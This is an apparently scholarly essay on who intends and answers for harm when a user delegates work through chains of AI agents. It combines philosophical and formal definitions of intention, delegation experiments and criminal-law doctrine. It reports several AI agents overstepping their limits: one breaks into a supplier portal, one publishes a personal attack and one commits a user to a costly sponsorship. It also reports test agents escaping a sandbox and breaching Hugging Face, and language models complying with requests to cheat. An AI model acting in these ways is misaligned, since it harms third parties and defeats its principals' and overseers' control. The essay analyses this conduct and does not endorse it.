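A case from the philosophical literature supports the first premise. Louis plans to kill his uncle. On the way to the uncle's house, he gets so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to run him over, because he didn't know who was in the road.

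The premise that intending an act requires having it in mind is plausible only if a person can have an act in mind under a general description, such as "whatever paperwork is missing". If having an act in mind means picturing that particular act, the premise is false. A traveller who has decided on Daytona Beach intends to book a hotel before she has picked one, and people who hire a plumber intend the leak to be repaired, though they couldn't name the methods.

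The second premise must then use the same general sense, which makes it much less secure. The owner did have in mind that some agent would do something about incomplete invoices, and C's act might be one of those things. The argument therefore protects her only when C's act falls outside every general description she had in mind. It clearly protects her in version one, where she had ruled payment out. In the other two versions, whether it protects her depends on how much her general description covered.

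A stricter first premise would help her more. Many philosophers hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, which would explain why "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds odd. An owner who thinks the break-in is as likely as not doesn't believe it will happen, so on this view she doesn't intend it. Others explain the oddness differently. And if the man who pumps for wages does poison the household intentionally, showing that the owner didn't intend the break-in wouldn't show that she had no part in doing it.

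### How far "whatever works" reaches

Some users explicitly leave the means open. The owner in version three says "get it sorted, I don't need to know how". Almost nobody who says this intends everything it literally covers, which is any act that produces complete invoices, including forging the delivery record or threatening the supplier's clerk.

A more accurate account would limit what she intends to whatever she would have agreed to if asked, but it would make her intention depend on a conversation that never took place. She might well agree to something that had never crossed her mind, and agreeing to a proposal is different from already having planned it.

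Bratman's theory suggests a better limit. Since a person's plans must be consistent with one another, a blanket intention covers only the options that her other plans leave open. An owner who means to keep her supplier's goodwill and stay within the law has in effect excluded a break-in from "whatever works", whether or not she thought of one. But people rarely list what they have excluded, so an outsider has to guess it from how they usually behave.

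People can disagree widely about which options an operator left open to an agent. In February 2026, a software maintainer said that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on the maintainer after the agent's code contribution was rejected. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the operator had reportedly let the agent find bugs, submit fixes, respond to activity on the site and write a blog, with minimal prompts, and didn't review the post. "Respond" and "blog" cover a hostile article, but an operator who expected notes about bugs hadn't left that option open in the sense relevant to planning.

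### Two formal definitions, with numbers

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if guaranteeing it by other means would remove her reason to act. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

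Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had proposed a similar definition earlier. Write $E[U(a)]$ for the value a person expects from act $a$. She intends to affect an outcome $O$ by doing $a$ if

$$E[U(a)] \le \max_{b}\, E[U(b \text{ with } O \text{ fixed as } a \text{ would leave it})]$$

where $b$ ranges over a chosen set of alternatives. In words, once $O$ is taken care of, some alternative is at least as good. $O$ may also be one of several outcomes that only together have this effect, provided that none of them is superfluous.

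Suppose the owner in version three values complete invoices at 10, the effort of writing the message at −1, and a break-in at −2. She thinks it equally likely that getting the record will require a break-in or only ordinary work. Sending the message is worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 to her if it takes a break-in and 10 − 1 = 9 if it doesn't, which averages 8. Saying nothing is worth 0.

If she were guaranteed the complete invoices, saying nothing would be worth 10, more than the 8 that sending is worth, so she intends to get them. If she were guaranteed only the break-in, in the cases where sending would have led to one, saying nothing would be worth 10 − 2 = 8 in those cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 4. That is less than sending is worth, so on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition she doesn't intend the break-in. With these values, she would intend it only if she were at least 90% sure that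 the job needed one.

Whether she intends the break-in depends on the alternative to which her message is compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave that choice to whoever applies the definition, and suggest including what society regards as the moral choice. Here that might be the same request with "but only by lawful means" added. The limited request is worth −1 if only a break-in would work and 9 otherwise, an average of 4. If the break-in is also guaranteed, the limited request is worth 7 or 9, an average of 8, the same as the message she sent. On this comparison she does intend the break-in, because it accounts for what she expected to gain by leaving out the limit, and any chance of a break-in above zero is enough for her to intend it. Silence is a natural alternative for explaining why she asked at all, but the complaint is that she asked without setting a limit, so the limited request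 seems the fairer comparison.

The definition that Ward and colleagues give can count the break-in as intended even when the alternative is silence, because it allows different reasons in different circumstances. If the break-in is guaranteed where only that would work, and complete invoices are guaranteed where ordinary work would do, silence is worth 8 or 10. The average is 9, which beats 8. Either guarantee alone is not enough, since they give 4 and 5. In effect, she intends a break-in if one is needed. This result depends on a technical reading of their rule against superfluous outcomes. If a guarantee of complete invoices in both circumstances counts as the smaller set, because it fixes only one kind of outcome, the break-in no longer counts as intended.

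Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in the earlier work. They imagine an app that recommends videos and gains most when a viewer falls asleep with it running, though it can't influence whether that happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for which result an agent intends, the app intends the sleep and not the ordinary viewing that explains its choices. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence. This fits the trusting owner, who can't intend a break-in because her beliefs don't include one.

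What an agent intends also depends on how the facts are divided. In a well-known puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the bystander intends the man to be hit but not to die if these are separate facts, and intends his death if they are a single fact. Someone could defend C in the same way, by arguing that it meant to get past the login but not to do so without permission. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single fact is right when the person can't imagine one part without the other. C had no login, so it could hardly have imagined getting in with permission.

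### Whether an AI agent can intend anything

The calculations treat the owner as the decision-maker, but the formulas don't require a human. Ward and colleagues offer a version that needs no access to the agent's beliefs. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. The same test could be applied to C by running it again with the delivery record already in its folder. If C then left the portal alone, getting the record would have been its reason for breaking in.

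This is the functional view, on which intending consists in how a system selects and adjusts what it does. Bratman's account of plans partly supports it. The saved plan of Anthropic's lead research agent, for example, does much of what plans do for people. The functional view also distinguishes what a system pursues from what its makers wanted. Ward and colleagues discuss a video-game agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The designers wanted the agent to collect coins, but getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did.

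Sceptics think this stretches the word "intend". Ward and colleagues themselves cite the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who warns against saying that language models believe, know or intend. Yao writes that current systems have no normative commitments and don't form intentions to do something together with a user, but give the user a "functional illusion" of cooperation. On this view, A's brief to B is the sort of text that an assistant with intentions would write, but A has none. A related view is that A merely transmits the owner's intention, as a telephone does.

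The idea that agents only pass messages along, like a telephone, doesn't fit the evidence well. GPT-5 added a musician's name to a brief about a novel, and agents throughout the experiments chose what to include and what to leave out. A noisy line can change a message, but it doesn't add plausible details that serve the task. The view that agents only simulate intention is harder to dismiss, because someone who holds it can accept that agents behave in all these ways and still deny that behaviour is enough for intention.

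The behavioural test also has weaknesses. Ward and colleagues concede that it may attribute intentions to anything that adapts to changes, which covers a very wide range of systems. They also report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, either the model hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name made it weigh harm more heavily. Rerunning C could mislead in the same way if the change to its brief also alerted it that the portal was off limits.

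The functional view seems good enough for explaining and predicting what C does. An investigator can use the explanation "C wanted the record" to work out what to change. It doesn't follow that C can take the blame in place of a person. When OpenAI said of the Medicare breach that its models had taken actions the company did not intend, it was describing its own intentions. If C has an intention, that doesn't mean OpenAI or the owner had one.

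### Looking at the record instead of the mind

In a June 2026 paper, Yao tries to avoid most of these problems. Yao thinks a court can't rely on either the user's mind or the model's internals, because vague requests make a user's intent hard to prove and nobody can yet read a model's internals reliably enough. Yao instead uses Bratman's work to decide which outward facts to look for.

Bratman has an account of acting together as well as of acting alone. Two people share an activity when each intends that they do it together, their plans fit into each other, each responds to the other, both stay committed, and all this is common knowledge between them. Yao doesn't claim that a person and an AI agent meet these conditions. The conditions serve as a checklist of what can fail, and the failures point to variables that the law already uses. Control concerns whether the user's plan extended to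 the means. Authorisation concerns whether the harmful step belonged to the undertaking she approved. Reliance concerns whether she had what she needed to judge the agent's work. Deviation is the point at which the agent's path left the undertaking. (Yao also lists foreseeability.)

The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Yao's analysis, Heyneman's plan went no further than the goal of getting access to Davos, and the agent worked out how to achieve it. Nobody had proposed the sponsorship to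 him.

To sort such cases, Yao would have a court use the interaction log to answer four questions. Did a human set an overall goal? Do the agent's stated sub-goals or tool calls link the harmful step to that goal, as means to an end? Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions? Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected third parties, and did the agent take it without anyone confirming it? A step that is linked to the user's goal but unauthorised counts as a bad means to that goal, while a step that has no such link or serves a new final aim counts as the agent's own departure.

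Yao says little about chains of agents beyond predicting that their records will be harder to follow. The scheme is difficult to apply to chains because one agent's means are the next agent's goal. For example, "Have B check the invoices" is one part of A's method but B's whole assignment. Each agent can pursue the goal it was given while the chain as a whole departs from the owner's goal. A court would have to compare C's payment with the owner's message rather than with the instructions C followed.

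### Where the definitions disagree

Applied to the owner, the accounts give roughly these answers. Version three assumes that she gave the break-in an even chance.

| Did the owner intend it? | One: false payment | Two: break-in | Three: break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe: an act under a description she recognised | No | No | Doubtful |
| Bratman: part of her plan, blanks included | No, she had excluded it | Probably not | Yes, if she had left it open |
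| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, compared with silence | No | No | No |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, compared with a limited request | No | No | Yes |
| Ward and colleagues, compared with silence | No | No | Yes, on one reading |
| Yao, who asks about the log and not about intent | Unauthorised, perhaps a new aim | Her goal, unauthorised means | As in two, perhaps with a waiver |

All of them imply that the owner didn't intend the false payment. The genuine invoices that C paid in the same batch are harder for them to handle. She intended to pay those suppliers eventually, so C brought about something she wanted, but too early and against her instruction. This looks like another case of the right result being reached in the wrong way. Yao's questions don't settle it either, because paying a bill isn't a means of getting it ready for approval, but it does serve her purpose in wanting it ready.

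In version two, nobody would say the owner intended the break-in, but on the functional view C did. The break-in would then be deliberate even though no person intended it. Someone who holds that C only simulates intention would say that no person or agent in the chain intended it.

They disagree about version three for two reasons. Philosophers who think that intending requires belief will say that an even chance is too low, and that the owner took a risk, which criminal law treats as a separate category. The formal definitions do not require belief, but their answer depends on whether one asks why she sent the message or why she sent it without a limit.

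Yao's method avoids that choice but can't distinguish her from the perfectly trusting owner who typed the same words. In Yao's view, an informed, specific waiver of control might increase a user's share of the fault, but "I don't need to know how" is neither informed nor specific on its face. The two owners differ in how likely each thought a break-in was, but neither included that estimate in what she typed.

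## How delegation changes what people and models are willing to do

The trusting owner and the one who half expected a break-in typed the same instruction, but its vagueness may still be evidence of which owner wrote it. A user who hopes for an improper act has a reason to be vague that a trusting user lacks. If she doesn't specify the means, she can benefit from the act without ordering it and later say she never asked for it.

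Psychologists describe two ways in which delegation can make it easier to cause harm. Moral distance is the separation between a person and the harm she causes, as when someone else carries it out or she never sees the victim. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to take less responsibility when others share it. Neither requires a plan to escape blame, so both could affect the invoice owner even if she has never thought about deniability. She never sees the supplier's portal, and three agents stand between her and it.

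### Cheating by setting a goal

The most direct evidence about machines comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid 597 people in the United States to report ten die rolls, from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

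| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Picked one of three sets of examples to train the program | Picked the accurate set | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Set it fully to accuracy | About 15% |

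A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures for those who did. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of lying. Someone who writes "if I roll a two, report a six" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the program.

This doesn't explain why people who wrote rules were less honest than people who reported in person, which the researchers had not expected. Someone who writes a rule can't plausibly deny what they intended. Delegating the act seems to have made some people more willing to lie even when they had to describe the lie exactly, as moral distance would predict.

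The 15% figure probably overstates how dishonest people became. The dial had seven positions and only one counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues also compared the size of the reported rolls, so a small nudge of the dial counted as a small lie, and the main findings held. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable, but the drop from 95% to 15% is a poor measure of its size.

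### Asking in words, and who complies

The owner typed a sentence instead of setting a dial. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in their own words, far fewer cheated than with the dial, even though they could be as vague as they liked. By the participants' own account, 25% of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, about the same as with explicit rules.

Some participants did hint that they wanted the machine to cheat. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told it to do what it thought was right, then added "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Independent raters thought that 40% of the instructions asked for dishonesty, a higher share than the writers themselves reported. Most of the difference was in requests for partial cheating, which the raters found in 25% of instructions and the writers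 in 10%. The writers may have understated what they wanted, or the raters may have seen hints that nobody intended. Anyone who tries to judge the owner's intent from her message faces the same problem.

In the die-roll task, people asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task in which participants earned money and then reported it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, participants asked machines to declare slightly less of the income than they asked of humans (82.9% versus 85.0%).

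The human and machine agents receiving the instructions differed much more. When told to cheat fully, human agents did so in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though refusing lost them money. Language models did so in about 60% of cases in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 or 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on most of them. Cheating fell most when the user's own instruction ended with a sentence that flatly forbade misreporting.

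An owner who hints at an improper request to a human clerk risks a refusal or an awkward question, and each further delegate in a chain is another chance for someone to object. If three people each complied 40% of the time, independently, the request would get through all of them about 6% of the time, compared with about 86% for three models that each complied 95% of the time. Real delegates aren't independent, and people may object less when they only have to pass a request along.

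### People who pass on orders

The classic evidence on how delegation changes what people are willing to do comes from Stanley Milgram. In 1961 and 1962, he told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. Participants didn't know the shocks were fake. In the standard version, about 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In a version where the participant was not directly responsible for giving the shock, 92.5% continued to the end, according to Macmillan's textbook table, *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*.

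In an Australian version of the Milgram experiment, Kilham and Mann (1974) divided the job between a transmitter, who passed on the order, and an executant, who pressed the switch. Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, reports that only 28% of executants obeyed fully (40% of the men and 16% of the women), the lowest rate he found in any standard version of the experiment. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, summarize earlier experiments as finding that intermediaries were more obedient than people who carried out the harm.

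An unpublished 1982 study by Shelton, which Blass also describes, put participants closer to the position of someone who directs others. Shelton had them read a detailed account of Milgram's experiment and then supervise a similar one. The "teacher" under their orders was an actor who acted increasingly distressed and pleaded to stop. Even so, 22 of the 24 supervisors kept ordering the teacher to raise the shocks to the maximum. Knowing about Milgram's results evidently didn't help them recognise their own part in the harm.

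Milgram argued that a person under orders feels responsible to the authority but not for what the authority tells her to do. This explanation fits the intermediary better than the owner, since nobody gives the owner orders. *Only giving orders?*, another study of commanders and the people who obey them, considers the possibility that both feel little responsibility, the commander because she doesn't carry out the act and the subordinate because he didn't choose it.

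Caspar and colleagues had participants act as commanders who freely chose whether to order real, mildly painful shocks. Participants earned five euro cents for each shock, and either a person or a mechanical device pressed the button. They ordered about 24 of a possible 60 shocks in both cases. They also rated themselves about equally responsible, at 81% with the person and 82% with the device, compared with 56% when they only relayed the experimenter's orders.

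So people don't necessarily feel less responsible when a machine is at the end of the chain. But these commanders chose every shock and watched the victim's hand twitch on a screen, whereas the owner in version three chose no particular act and saw nothing. The experiment also left out the uncertainty that she could use as an excuse.

### Hiring someone else to be selfish

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, studied whether people delegate in order to be selfish. Participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals tended to choose the agents who gave the least. A principal in this position can get a selfish outcome by choosing a selfish agent, without ever telling the agent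 to be selfish.

In a side experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how human and machine agents had reported earlier die rolls and let them select one. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A user can therefore express a preference for improper means through the agent she picks, even if her instructions ask for nothing improper.

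Delegation doesn't always have this effect. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let people choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision for themselves gave less than agents did. Selfish people in that experiment apparently felt no need to use an agent to avoid blame. Repeated hiring may explain the different result in Hamman and colleagues' experiments, since it lets stingy agents win business. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating to machines made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Deciding whether to help prevent a loss to one's own group is different from deciding whether to take money from a stranger, so the results from the two kinds of game can both be right.

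### Who gets the blame

Delegation can also protect the person who delegates. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports experiments in which a participant could choose a fair split of money, choose an unfair one, or leave the choice to someone else. The experimenters let participants assign punishments and used these to measure whom they held responsible. Those who delegated escaped much of the punishment for an unfair result because responsibility shifted to the delegate. Avoiding punishment was also a strong motive for delegating.

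Using a go-between is not enough to shift blame. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced how the money would be split. Recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily when the spokesperson announced an unfair split, which Garofalo and Rott attribute to the way the spokesperson delivered the news. Unlike a spokesperson, who has no say in the decision, the agents in the invoice chain make choices. They therefore look more like Bartling and Fischbacher's delegates, although software can't be fined.

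None of these experiments had people punish a user for a machine's choice, but a psychological theory called dyadic morality offers some predictions. According to the theory, people judge a wrong by picturing one intentional wrongdoer and one victim, and they simplify more complicated cases to fit. In *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Varshney (2026) writes that people often treat an intermediary as a tool of whoever directs it. People also look for a human to hold accountable when an AI system does harm, because they can't punish or forgive the system itself.

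On that account, the owner may take the blame for everything her agents did. But the theory also holds that each member of a group gets less blame when people see the group as jointly responsible. Varshney writes each member's share as the group's agency divided by its size, so an owner seen as one of four parties, alongside companies X, Y and Z, would carry a quarter of it. The theory thus predicts that people will blame her more if they see the chain as her tool than if they see it as a group that shares responsibility. Varshney restates the theory but doesn't test it.

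The evidence is better for another effect that Varshney describes, the Knobe effect. Suppose a chief executive starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care what it does to the environment. If it harms the environment, people tend to say he did so intentionally, but if it helps, they don't say he helped intentionally, even though his attitude is the same in both cases. A judge or juror who learns that C broke into a portal may likewise find intent in "I don't need to know how", when they would have found none if C had phoned the supplier. This bias would affect the trusting owner as much as the suspicious one.

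### Responsibility in teams of models

Agents may also behave differently when other agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money. In the team version, a project manager divided the work among eight coding agents.

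The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs did. The difference was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 points with Opus 4.7, and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. The problem doesn't always grow with capability, however. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to trade popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

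To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than a single agent. Some agents that noticed the harm ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's concern. Across all the models, a single agent caught an estimated 24 percentage points more cases than a team. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to four points, too small to distinguish from chance.

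Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that diffusion of responsibility accounts for most of the gap on this task, but the statistics are less conclusive than they look. Adjusting for testing and noticing alone left a gap of 17 points. Most of the reduction therefore came from also adjusting for attempts at a fix, and trying to fix such a program is nearly the same as making it catch more cases. In the recommender task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

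The results of the attempted remedies are more persuasive. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. Putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, worked better, and worked best when combined with a written safety document. We would expect these results if agents in a team leave a problem to others unless it is clearly theirs.

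A simpler explanation is that the coding agents did as they were told. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to stay within their assignments, and that an agent that goes beyond its assignment can do harm too. In the invoice chain, staying within its assignment would have kept C out of the portal. The finding is more relevant to A and B. If C reported that it had found a way around a login, B might treat this as C's business and never tell A, although either A or B might have objected if it had been doing the whole job alone.

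In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models from a wider range of developers. They found that four carried out more harmful requests under delegation and two carried out fewer.

A lower refusal rate in a chain doesn't by itself show why a model refuses less often. An agent given one piece of a job may be unable to see what the piece is for, or it may treat a brief from another agent as already approved. Either could happen without the model feeling less responsible, or feeling anything. Caspar and colleagues could ask their participants how responsible they felt, but a language model's answer to that question would be weak evidence of why it complied.

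### What the vague request says about the owner

An owner's vagueness is evidence of suspicion only so far as suspicious owners are vague more often than trusting ones. Write $S$ for an owner who suspects that the assistant will use improper means, $T$ for one who trusts it, and $V$ for the words "I don't need to know how". Then

$$\frac{P(S\mid V)}{P(T\mid V)}=\frac{P(V\mid S)}{P(V\mid T)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(T)}$$

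The odds that the owner was suspicious, given what she typed, are the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times likelier a suspicious owner is to type it than a trusting one. Suppose one owner in ten is suspicious, and 60% of suspicious owners use the phrase but only 20% of trusting ones do. Among 100 owners, 6 suspicious and 18 trusting ones will use it. The phrase raises the chance that an owner was suspicious from 10% to 25%, but three quarters of the owners who typed it were trusting.

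Those percentages are invented, and the experiments don't supply real ones. Köbis and colleagues assigned people to the dial or the rules, so their results show that people cheat more when they have a vague way to give instructions, but not that people who want to cheat seek out vagueness. Their second experiment came closest to testing this. They expected more people to delegate when they could use the dial than when they had to write rules, but about half delegated in either case. The stakes were also only a few cents. An owner who could save hours of chasing suppliers has more to gain from a hint, but also much more to lose if the break-in is discovered.

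We can probably learn more from the facts around the message than from the message itself. Busy people often say "I don't need to know how," and they have assistants largely so that they don't need to know. It would be stronger evidence if the owner used to ask where A got its documents and stopped after she heard about its methods, or if she declined A's offer to explain. Her wish for complete invoices isn't evidence either way, because a trusting owner would want them too.

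In version three, the strongest evidence against her is that she had some idea of how the assistant got records and used the assistant anyway. Her choice resembles that of the participants who picked an agent with a history of dishonesty. It suggests that she was willing to benefit from a break-in, which falls short of intending one. Criminal law has a separate doctrine, wilful blindness, for people who avoid confirming what they suspect.

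Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. If A had asked the owner for permission to get around a supplier's login, she would have had to say yes or no, and her answer would have been much better evidence of what she wanted than her original request.

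## Criminal intent when the act is done through an intermediary

If A had asked the owner whether to get around a login and she had said yes, a prosecutor would have a fairly simple case. Without such an answer, the prosecutor must still prove beyond reasonable doubt what she had in mind, and for most serious crimes carelessness is not enough. Showing that she started the chain and that it ended in a break-in would prove a harmful act (*actus reus*) but not the required guilty mind (*mens rea*).

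### Four mental states, several handoffs away

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code defines purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, and applies them to each element of an offence separately. A computer break-in has at least two elements, getting into the computer and lacking permission to do so. An owner whose agents break in can be fully aware of one element and mistaken about the other.

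| Mental state | About someone getting into the portal | About the lack of permission |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants it to happen, as an end or as a means | She knows, believes or hopes that there is none |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain that her request will lead to it | She knows that there is none |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it and goes ahead | She is aware of such a risk that there is none |
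| Negligence | She fails to notice such a risk, in gross departure from reasonable care | She fails to notice such a risk that there is none |

An owner who wants the portal broken into, and words her request to bring that about, has the same purpose whether one agent passes it on or ten do. But a longer chain makes it harder for her to know that a break-in will result. Suppose she is 90% sure that A will pass the job on in a form that invites a break-in, 90% sure that B will then do the same, and 90% sure that C will then go through with it. She should put the probability of a break-in at about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), well short of practical certainty.

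Recklessness is a more realistic charge against someone far up the chain. The Code sets no percentage for a "substantial" risk, and it requires weighing the risk against the reason for taking it. A surgeon may take a 10% risk of killing a patient who would otherwise die, but hardly anyone would accept a 10% risk of a break-in to complete an invoice. The owner must also actually be aware of the risk of the crime in question, so a general distrust of software isn't enough if the owner didn't realize it might enter a supplier's system without permission.

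Negligence requires no awareness at all, so legislatures seldom make it enough for a serious crime. Where a statute doesn't mention a mental state, the Code demands at least recklessness. (Civil negligence, which is easier to prove, matters for compensation and not for punishment.)

### The innocent agent

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through others. If a poisoner kills someone by sending a bottle with a courier who thinks it contains medicine, the poisoner commits murder and the courier, whom lawyers call an innocent agent, commits no crime. Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a person is accountable for another's act if he has the mental state the offence requires and causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do it.

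C is not a person, so that clause doesn't literally cover it, but a prosecutor hardly needs the clause. A burglar who flies a drone through a window commits burglary by his own conduct, using the drone as a tool, and so does anyone who deliberately uses C to break in. The federal equivalent, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if he or someone else did it directly. It doesn't require that a person do the act, so the problem doesn't arise.

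The poisoner would still be a murderer if the bottle passed through three couriers. The rule attributes the act to the person at the start of the chain, but only if that person already has the guilty mind. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example in which the person doesn't. A user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user caused the copying, in the sense that it wouldn't have happened without the request, but didn't intend any infringement. Copyright claims are mostly civil, but the same difficulty arises in criminal law.

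### Complicity, conspiracy and wilful blindness

Under the Code, an accomplice must help or encourage someone else's crime with the purpose of promoting it, and knowing about the crime is not enough. Complicity also requires that someone else commit a crime. C can't commit one, so the owner could be an accomplice only to a human, such as an engineer at company Z who deliberately built C to defeat logins. But the owner may not know that company Z exists, in which case she can hardly have the purpose of helping its engineer.

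Accomplice liability also depends on when a person learns of the crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that someone who joins a drug deal aids a companion's gun crime only if he learned of the gun early enough to walk away. By the same reasoning, an owner who first hears about the break-in when A reports back has learned too late to be an accomplice to it, whatever she then does with the record.

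Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime. A, B and C exchange messages that look like agreements, but for legal purposes no person is agreeing to anything. The humans in the chain do have agreements, such as the owner's contract with company X, but a contract for bookkeeping help isn't an agreement to break into computers. A federal rule makes each conspirator liable for the others' foreseeable crimes, but it applies only once there is a conspiracy, so it doesn't help a prosecutor here.

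Wilful blindness looks much more promising. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code is broader in that it doesn't require deliberate steps. It treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, unless the person actually believes the fact doesn't exist. But it covers only existing facts, such as that an assistant gets records by getting around logins. For a future result, such as a job ending in a break-in, the Code requires practical certainty.

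The doctrine concerns what a person believed, so it applies in the same way when the intermediary is software. Someone carrying a suitcase for a drug dealer has to make some effort not to know what is in it. The invoice owner doesn't have to do anything to stay ignorant, because A doesn't report C's methods and may not know them. With each added handoff, more of her ignorance comes from how the product works, and it becomes harder to show that she took steps to preserve it. Company X can rely less on this argument, because it decides what A records and reports. If X decided to stop keeping logs after a bad incident, that would be a deliberate step.

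### Intrusions that nobody ordered

None of these routes leads to a conviction if no person had the required mental state. The argument runs as follows.

1. A crime of intentional access requires a person who intended the access.
2. An AI agent is not a person.
3. Nobody in the chain intended the access, and nobody was practically certain of it or wilfully blind to it.
4. So nobody committed the crime, even though a human who knowingly did the same thing would have.

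Several intrusions in 2026 seem to fit this description. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet) and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability, and had left one link to the outside through another company's software. The models found a flaw in that software on July 9 and breached Hugging Face two days later, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, which found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack. If people had posted the board's 70,000 messages and files, these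 would be strong evidence of a conspiracy.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties of unwanted activity by its agents, including the use of exposed credentials to get past access controls. Accounts of the Hugging Face case differ on what the agents were supposed to be doing. At a Washington panel covered in Keith's *Panel* (2026), Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation described a training run, not a hacking test, in which the agents looked for information about how OpenAI was scoring them. The difference bears on intent because in a hacking test, humans asked for hacking, though only of targets inside the sandbox.

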